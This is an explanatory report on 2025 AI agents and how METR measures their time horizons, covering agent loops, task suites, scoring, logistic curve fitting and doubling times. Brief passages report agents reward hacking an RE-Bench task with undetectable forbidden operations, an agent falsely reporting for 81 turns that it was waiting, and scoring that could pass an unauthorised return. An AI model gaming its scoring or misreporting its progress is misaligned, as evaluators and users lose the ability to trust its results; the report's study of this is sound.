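# AI agents in 2025: how long a task they could complete, and how that is measured

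## What an AI agent is and what makes a task long

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, receives the result, and continues towards a goal that a person has set. While a chatbot only replies to messages, an agent can also edit files, fill in forms and place orders. During 2025 agents became ordinary commercial products, and researchers increasingly described their ability by the length of the tasks they could complete. The meaning of a claim that an agent can manage "a two-hour task" depends on whose time was measured and who judged the result.

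People in the field do not agree on what "agent" means. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently" when the company launched what it called its first agent. The programmer Simon Willison repeated this definition in *Introducing Operator* and called the term notoriously vague. Anyone can at least check whether a product meets the mechanical definition, a model using tools in a loop.

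### The loop

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"), gives the model its tools, carries out the actions and keeps the record. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a request to run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

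Suppose a website lets people log in with an empty password, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a bug of this kind as its sample coding task, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* lists the usual order of actions. A run might start with a prompt containing the developer's request, some standing instructions, a description of each tool and a note on the current folder. The model replies with a command that searches the code for the word "password". The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, a list of four files, to the model's input. The model then asks for the contents of the login file, and after that for a run of the existing tests. They all pass despite the bug, which shows that none of them checks for an empty password.

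So the model edits the code to reject empty passwords, adds a test for that case, and runs the tests again. One fails because a login request with no password field now crashes the program. The model fixes this with a second edit, and the tests pass. A style checker then flags the formatting of one line. The model corrects it in a third edit, runs the tests one last time, and writes the developer a message describing the changes. The whole task takes ten tool calls. A chatbot without tools would have returned the first edit, which still had the crash.

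The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex resends the whole history each time and the prompt keeps growing. The prompt and the model's output must together fit in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request and exhaust the window. Codex then "compacts" the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. The agent can keep working, but it has to look up again anything the shorter list leaves out.

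A computer-use agent operates a whole desktop, using the same loop with screenshots as input. The model in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) receives a screenshot, works out the next step in text, and outputs a click, a scroll or some typing. It then receives a new screenshot. A browser agent works only with web pages, which it may receive as screenshots or as the page's code.

A model and its scaffold only work together, so a test score measures both, as Anthropic explicitly says. The same model in a better scaffold therefore counts as a different agent when measuring performance.

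### How chatbots became agents

Language models could call tools well before 2025, but they later became better at continuing after the first few calls, probably in large part because of two developments in training. The first was the reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working before it answers, so it can plan or abandon a failed approach. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1, from December 2024. The second was reinforcement learning on tasks that involve tools. The developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the tests and score each attempt without a person checking it. People outside the companies can't easily tell how much each development contributed.

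AI companies released agents in quick succession in 2025. Anthropic had demonstrated a Claude model operating a computer in October 2024. On 23 January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes as an agent with its own web browser. At first it was available only to American subscribers to the $200-a-month plan. Its model combined the vision of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, with reasoning trained through reinforcement learning. In April OpenAI released Codex CLI, a coding agent that competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), combined Operator's clicking and typing with "deep research", a feature that gathers sources and writes a report, and added a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places its model in the same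 family as the reasoning model o3. Companies also built agents into web browsers. The search company Perplexity launched Comet in July, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October.

OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent within six months, and removed ChatGPT agent from ChatGPT in August 2026. Test results for both therefore describe products that nobody can try any more.

### Four ways for a task to be long

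A task's length can be measured in steps, tokens, the agent's clock time, or the time a skilled person would need. Only the last describes the task itself rather than a particular run.

The number of steps in a run can overstate the length of the task, because an agent's mistakes add steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a failed run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Because of this mistake, the run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions. It made two changes to the outside world, both wrong. A new employee would presumably have needed a few minutes once Alex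 answered. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

The run-based measures also depend on what is counted and how. Bolin counts everything from the user's request to the final message as one turn, while in the Alex Turner case the 81 turns are single passes through the loop. Token counts are even more ambiguous. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the final prompt holds about 200,000 tokens, but a scaffold that resends the history at every step has sent about ten million. Either number could fairly be reported as the tokens used. Clock time varies with how fast the hosting company runs the model, which is one reason why METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, does not report it.

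METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Its best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, is the human completion time of tasks that an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. It is not the time an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects this misreading first in its list of questions. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent a fraction of that. They are faster partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would write in several attempts.

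Adding up human hours can overstate how long a task is. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would take one person a thousand hours, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people, or a thousand parallel copies of a model, could each solve one without knowing what the others had found. An agent that solves nine in ten would return about 900 good solutions, and its failures would not affect the rest. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where the hours depend on one another because each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

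This kind of dependence can make a task long even when each part is easy. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending business. The individual decisions are simple, but runs exceed 20 million tokens, and the agent has difficulty keeping track of orders and deliveries. Wang and colleagues therefore define a "long-horizon" task by whether the outcome depends on retaining state, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors across many interactions, rather than by a set number of steps. That seems the better description of what makes a task long, but human time became the usual measure partly because, unlike this definition, it gives a number.

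### What counts as success

Measuring any of this requires a task suite, which is a fixed set of tasks, each with a starting environment and a scoring rule. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the rule. It depends on the exact wording of a task as much as on the agent. In a small table of trials that OpenAI published with Operator, the agent added a shopping list to a to-do application in 10 out of 10 attempts. It found a suitable London concert hall in 8 out of 10 attempts when the request spelled out the hours and pointed to the website's filters, and in 3 out of 10 when the request left those hints out. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

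Scoring can be automatic, where a program applies the rule, or holistic, where a person judges whether the result is usable as it stands. A good automatic rule checks the outcome itself and ignores the agent's account of it. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the scorer checks whether the reservation exists in the database. For the login bug, the scorer would run tests that the agent has not seen, one with an empty password and one with no password. Such checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can pass an agent that should fail or fail one that should pass. *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, compares the shop's database at the end of a conversation with the correct one. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who created the test, concede that an agent could pass after returning an item without the customer's consent, against the shop's policy. Anthropic reports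 that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor to *τ-bench* because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Some testers use a second language model as the judge, with written criteria. This captures more nuance, but somebody then has to check the model's judgments against people's.

The two kinds of scoring can give very different results. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. Reviewers then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without further work. The projects have unusually strict standards and the scaffold was basic, so the gap may be larger or smaller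 on other work. But METR also gives a reason to expect some gap in general. The kind of reinforcement learning that helped produce these agents rewards what a program can score, and documentation and readable code are hard to score that way.

Two measures with similar names describe how an agent performs over repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it by running each task n times and counting the successes, c. For each task, they divide the number of ways to pick k of the c successes by the number of ways to pick k of the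 n attempts, then average the results over all tasks. With four successes in six attempts, the estimate is 6/15, or 40%, for pass^2 and 14/15, or 93%, for pass@2.

Pass^k distinguishes between agents that have the same average success rate but differ in consistency. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of all attempts. Agent A solves the same half of the tasks every time, while agent B has a 50% chance on every task. Over eight attempts, A's pass^8 is still 50%, but B's is 0.4%. A user could learn which tasks to give A, but could not fully rely on B for any of them. Real agents fall somewhere between the two. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks in τ-bench, and in all eight attempts about 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight only about 2% of the time, so it must have been dependable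 on some tasks and poor on others.

Pass@k is useful only when something can pick out the successful attempt, as software tests often can. Without such a check, extra attempts help less. OpenAI let ChatGPT agent try each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, up to eight times and kept the answer with the highest self-reported confidence. The score rose only from 41.6 to 44.4. Much of the published record allows neither calculation. SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, and WebArena, a set of tasks on copied websites, report a single attempt per task, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that such benchmarks cannot measure reliability.

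### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the agents of 2025 in several ways, which address different questions. Timed task suites combine automatic scoring with human completion times to measure how demanding a self-contained task an agent completes at a given success rate. Researchers use statistical models of failure, built on such runs, to study why success falls as tasks grow and whether a success would repeat. Copied websites and desktops let a tester reset everything and inspect the end state, which makes agents comparable with one another. Tests on the live web give up some of that control to check whether agents can also handle real pages. Simulated workplaces and paid professional jobs test whether someone would accept the work, which is closer to an employer's question. Experiments with developers and code reviewers measure how agents affect people's speed and whether the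 agents' code is good enough to use. Usage records and surveys show what people hand over to agents, but they are weaker evidence of how well the agents did, because outside a test there is usually no agreed rule for scoring the result.

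## How a time horizon is measured

METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon in three steps. It times skilled people on a suite of tasks, runs the agent several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human times. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the procedure. METR has since changed the tasks, the software that runs them and one detail of how it fits the curve, but the three steps are the same.

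### The tasks

The 2025 suite has 170 tasks from three sets, and a program scores each task. Kwa and colleagues took 97 of the tasks from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These 97 tasks take people between one minute and 30 hours. Each comes with starting material, such as code or data, and written instructions that are usually no longer than a few paragraphs. All of them can be solved by typing commands.

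In a one-minute HCAST task, the agent has to find a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a nine-minute task, it has to find and fix a bug in the input files for oxDNA, a program that simulates molecules. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. It must write its own code for a graphics processor and aim to make the program thirty times faster without breaking any of its existing features.

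RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) contributes seven harder problems from machine-learning research, and METR counts each as eight hours. In one, the agent gets a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, have been scrambled. The agent has to recover as much of the model's original performance as it can, and is scored on how well the repaired model predicts test text.

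The remaining 66 tasks take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them, under the name Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), because the oldest language models fail everything longer. GPT-3, from 2020, scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench. One three-second SWAA task is to pick the shell script from four files: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. Others involve filling in a missing word of code, doing a sum, or choosing the team that should handle an alert. METR's staff drafted 71 questions without trying any model on them, so that they could not favor or disadvantage a particular model, and then dropped the questions that more than one person got wrong.

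The suite has few tasks that take between 15 seconds and four minutes, because SWAA concentrates on tasks of two to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. It therefore can't measure a horizon such as one minute with any precision.

### The human times

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and generally had the same instructions and tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out HCAST attempts in which someone had used a forbidden AI tool. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

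METR's employees timed the SWAA questions themselves. The contractors' setup adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds to an attempt, which is too much error for a task that takes three seconds. METR therefore built a web page that starts the clock after the general instructions and stops it when the person answers.

People made more than 800 timed attempts, or baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA questions, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks.

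METR calculates the length of each HCAST and SWAA task from successful attempts only. It takes the geometric mean of their times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If three people finish a task in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes, while the ordinary average is 110. METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that a person is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it. The geometric mean also keeps one very slow success from having too much effect on the task's length. Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts models' results better than the ordinary average, too.

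METR measures a task's length using only successful attempts, which means discarding almost half of the attempts at the longer tasks. David Rein, a METR researcher and one of the paper's coauthors, defends this choice in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded for the podcast AXRP in September 2025. A success shows that somebody can do the task in that time, while a failure may only mean that METR gave the task to a person who had never used the necessary tool or who got bored. The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to quit early, since they could then move on to a task where they were more likely to earn a bonus. Kwa and colleagues concede that counting only successes tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. They trust the lengths of the longest tasks least, because contractors often failed more than half of their attempts at these.

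For RE-Bench, METR fixed the time at eight hours and asked each contractor to reach the highest score they could, with AI tools allowed. It counted each task as eight hours long and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on that task.

Some tasks have no timed success, either because nobody tried them under test conditions or because everybody failed. A researcher estimates the length of these tasks from how long informal test runs took and from the lengths of similar tasks. Rein believes that one of them is to find a collision (two inputs that produce the same output) in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. In the 2025 suite, 148 tasks had baselines and 21 relied on estimates, for a total of 169, though the paper gives the total as 170 elsewhere. METR treats each length as exactly known in the later steps. *Robustness check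 of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops that assumption.

Test designers more often measure difficulty by how few people can answer a question than by how long a task takes people. Rein had helped write a test of that kind, with science questions at roughly PhD level. Models came to do well on it while still failing at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. By timing people who already have the right expertise, METR tries to take expertise out of the measurement and get closer to the number of actions a task requires. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that people who know how to solve a simple differential equation may take no longer to do so than to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, though the equation seems harder. Rein admitted that "number of actions" is imprecise.

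Human time is a fairly good predictor of whether models succeed, which is the better argument for using it. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours.

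### The agent's attempts

METR first chooses a scaffold. Most models in the 2025 paper ran in METR's basic scaffold, modular-public, which lets the model run Python code and shell commands and keeps the history within the context window. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle with tools, so METR moved it to a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and rates all six twice from −2 to 2. Triframe then runs the command with the highest average rating. METR now also considers commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex.

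METR makes these choices on a separate set of development tasks to avoid tuning the scaffold to the test. Engineers spent two to three weeks each on o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the other models in the paper got the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

The agent then attempts every task several times, starting fresh each time. The 2025 paper used eight runs per task, and METR now describes six. Each run has a time limit and a token limit. Rein put the token limit at about eight million in September 2025, and the scaffold shows the model this limit. If the limit were too low, the results would understate the model's ability, so METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. In the 2025 paper, most models stopped improving well before they reached their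 token limit. Cost was not much of a constraint either, since more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer at about $144 an hour would have charged for the same task.

Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Some HCAST tasks have a graded score, and to pass these the agent must reach the same target METR had set for the contractors. An agent can also reach a target by reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. One RE-Bench problem is to build a text-prediction model without certain operations, including division. Agents sometimes used the forbidden operations indirectly, in a way the scoring program could not detect, although Kwa and colleagues say this did not meaningfully affect their results.

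METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual review to find such runs. Several people then check the suspicious ones and agree on any changes to the scores. The runs for one model number about a thousand and could in theory finish within a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to read what the agent did.

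### Fitting the curve

For each task METR now has a human time and the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. It assumes that the chance of success, p, follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks towards 0 on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 1/2. Because the formula uses logarithms, the curve depends on ratios, so going from 30 minutes to an hour has the same effect as going from two hours to four.

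A hypothetical agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and the probability of success is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is +1.2 and p is about 23%.

| Human time for the task | Distance from the 60-minute horizon | Predicted success |
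|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 1 doubling shorter | 65% |
| 1 hour | none | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 4 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |
| 8 hours | 3 doublings longer | 14% |

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 means that b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by the slope, 0.6, gives 2.31 doublings, so the agent's 80% horizon is one hour halved 2.31 times, or about 12 minutes. That is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is realistic, since the 80% horizons in the 2025 paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. An agent with the same one-hour horizon at 50% but a slope of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and would be considerably more useful for half-hour jobs.

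METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the slope's value but not the curve. Its slope, β, is b divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so a b of 0.6 becomes a β of about 0.87. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is again 12 minutes.

METR estimates an agent's h and b by maximum likelihood, which means finding the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Suppose an agent passes a 15-minute task in six runs out of eight. A curve with h = 60 and b = 0.6 predicts a 77% pass rate for that task, close to the observed 75%. A curve with h = 240 and the same slope predicts 92%. The observed results are about 2.7 times as probable under the 60-minute curve. Results on other tasks will fit other values better, so a computer searches for the pair that makes the results across the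 whole suite most probable.

HCAST and SWAA consist of families of similar tasks, such as creating crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. When calculating a time horizon, METR therefore gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a single task with no similar ones, instead of 16 times as much.

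The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams. Exam statisticians usually estimate how hard a question is from all the test-takers' answers. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance by timing people on it, and fits each agent separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the older models' horizons, and the result is in minutes or hours instead of an abstract score. But the method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises across tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes.

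The logistic curve is also a choice, and METR has tried other shapes on the same data, including a survival curve that treats an agent's failure like a patient's death. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR called a mistake. The penalty made every curve a little too flat, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Confidence intervals and doubling times

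A different collection of tasks would have given a different horizon. METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the horizon would vary, imitating new collections by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. If the suite has 80 families, the computer draws 80 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families turn up more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family in the same way, then runs within each task. It then recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

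The intervals are wide, especially for strong agents, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Most of this width comes from the choice of tasks, and much less from variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

To estimate the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. If the line rises from 15 minutes to 60 minutes over 400 days, the horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is 200 days. The fit includes only models that were among the best at their release, which leaves out cheaper and faster ones. For 2019 to 2025,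 Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a bootstrap interval of 166 to 240 days.

That interval is much narrower than those of the single horizons because all the models face the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy four-hour tasks, every capable model looks better than it should, and the errors largely cancel when one compares models. Likewise, if METR had overstated every human time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel.

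### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

In January 2026 METR released a second version of the measurement, Time Horizon 1.1, and renamed the original Time Horizon 1.0. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and revised the wording, scoring or human times of 53 others. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program, or scoring that an agent could easily exploit.

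All the new tasks come from HCAST. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the complete HCAST set has 189 tasks in 78 families, and the new ones had not passed METR's quality checks in time for the first version. The new suite consists of 157 HCAST tasks, 66 SWAA tasks and five RE-Bench tasks. METR keeps most of them private so that developers don't train models on them. About 15% are public, including all five from RE-Bench.

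The new version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. This reduced the uncertainty for the strongest agents. The upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. But people had completed only five of the 31 tasks under timed conditions, so results for the strongest agents rely heavily on researchers' estimates of how long the other 26 would take a person.

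METR also replaced Vivaria, the software it had written in 2023 to run evaluations, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether the switch affected results, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its scaffold or prompts happened to suit them. With the new tasks, the difference nearly disappeared, and o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

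The change of tasks had a larger effect. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of a GPT-4 model from November 2023 fell by 57%, though the new figures generally lay within the old intervals. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them. Comparing one model's 1.0 figure with another's 1.1 figure therefore partly compares the task suites. METR's long trend under 1.1 also includes some old figures, because METR remeasured only 14 of 33 models and carried over the 1.0 figures for models from before 2023. Some of the models it didn't remeasure were no longer available, and others would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

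The best agents soon succeeded on most of the new suite as well, so METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it nearly saturated. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer.

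### What the number does not mean

A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run unattended for two hours. Rein says even the longer tasks take agents only about 10 to 50 actions.

An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR looked at the results of a GPT-5 agent, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

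People who need an agent to be right almost every time would like a 99% horizon, but METR does not publish one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and almost no scoring mistakes, because a handful of broken tasks would ruin the result.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do every job with eight-hour days, or any particular share of jobs. The suite covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ widely. The human times also come from people new to the project. When METR gave contractors a few problems from one of its own code repositories, they took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a capable freelancer on the first day than to an employee who knows the code.

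The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Instructions state the goal, and a program can score the result. No task requires working with other people, such as persuading colleagues to agree on what to build. Few tasks penalize a single mistake, and files typically change only when the agent edits them.

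## What the time-horizon measurements show

The longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured rose from about 40 minutes at the start of 2025, for OpenAI's o1, to almost five hours at the end of the year, for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the year's leading models have two published horizons, one from each version of METR's task suite.

### The leading agents of 2025

The table gives both sets of 50% horizons from METR, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

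| Model | Release in 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 (2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The January figures were published before the March 2026 correction, so they are slightly high for the newest models. The correction lowered estimates by at most 20%, and a cut that large would reduce Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to 256 minutes.

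The five models rank in the same order in both versions, but the gaps between them differ. In the 2025 figures, GPT-5's time horizon was 1.5 times o3's, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 2.1 times GPT-5's. In the January figures, the factors are 1.8 and 1.5, which makes GPT-5 the bigger advance. The size of each advance on METR's chart, which people debated in 2025, therefore depended partly on which tasks were in the suite.

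The two versions agree well over the whole year. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 5.2-fold in one and 5.3-fold in the other. That is about 2.4 doublings in nine months, with each doubling taking four months or slightly less. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an October 2025 article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cites growth at a similar pace, from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

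The table leaves out some models that briefly held the record. xAI's Grok 4 reached 109 minutes in July on the original suite, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 173 minutes in November, shortly before Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR did not add it to the chart until February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the next record holder a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which implies that GPT-5.2's was about six hours. The strongest agent of 2025 was therefore missing from every chart that METR published that year.

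### Reliability improved more slowly

The year's progress looks much smaller at the stricter standard of an 80% success rate. METR's 80% horizon was 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4, and 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. It was 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon grew by about a third, while the 50% horizon tripled.

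An agent's 50% and 80% horizons together determine the slope of its fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings longer. Dividing 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41. The same calculation gives 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for o3. With these slopes, the formula gives the success rate each curve predicts for tasks of other lengths.

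| Model | 80% horizon | 15-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 minutes | 84% | 60% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 20 minutes | 84% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 25 minutes | 86% | 66% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | 85% | 71% | 53% |

The four models perform almost equally on 15-minute tasks. On four-hour tasks Claude Opus 4.5 has a large lead, and The Decoder concludes that it "mainly shines on longer tasks". This is a fair reading of the curves, but they may exaggerate the contrast. Each curve has a single slope for short and long tasks, so unexpected successes on long tasks flatten it and can lower the predicted success rate on short ones. The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 also made these curves too flat. The 27-minute figure may well understate how reliable Claude Opus 4.5 was on half-hour tasks.

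METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same of higher reliability levels, which it does not measure. The 2025 figures fit that claim rather poorly. A few models from one year are not enough to disprove a trend that goes back to 2019, but someone who wanted to delegate half-hour tasks without checking the results gained much less in 2025 than one would expect from the headline numbers.

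The slow growth at 80% also fell short of a forecast that came with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The forecast used a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against this curve and could not see how any model would reach eight times that horizon within the year. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about a ninth of the forecast four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still had an 80% horizon of only about an hour when METR first measured it.

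### Why there are several doubling times

METR's best-known estimate is that the 50% horizon doubles about every seven months. It comes from a line fitted to the horizons of leading models from 2019 to 2025, beginning with GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds. Fitting only the more recent models gives a shorter doubling time. METR's January 2026 release gives doubling times from three starting dates for each version of the suite. The last two columns of the table show the newer doubling times as growth per year and the result of applying that growth to Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon.

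| Models in the fit | Doubling time, 1.0 | Doubling time, 1.1 | Growth per year, 1.1 | 320 minutes becomes, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | about 90 hours |

With a doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon doubles 365 / 196 = 1.86 times a year, so it grows about 3.6-fold (2^1.86). With a doubling time of 89 days, it doubles 4.1 times a year and grows about 17-fold.

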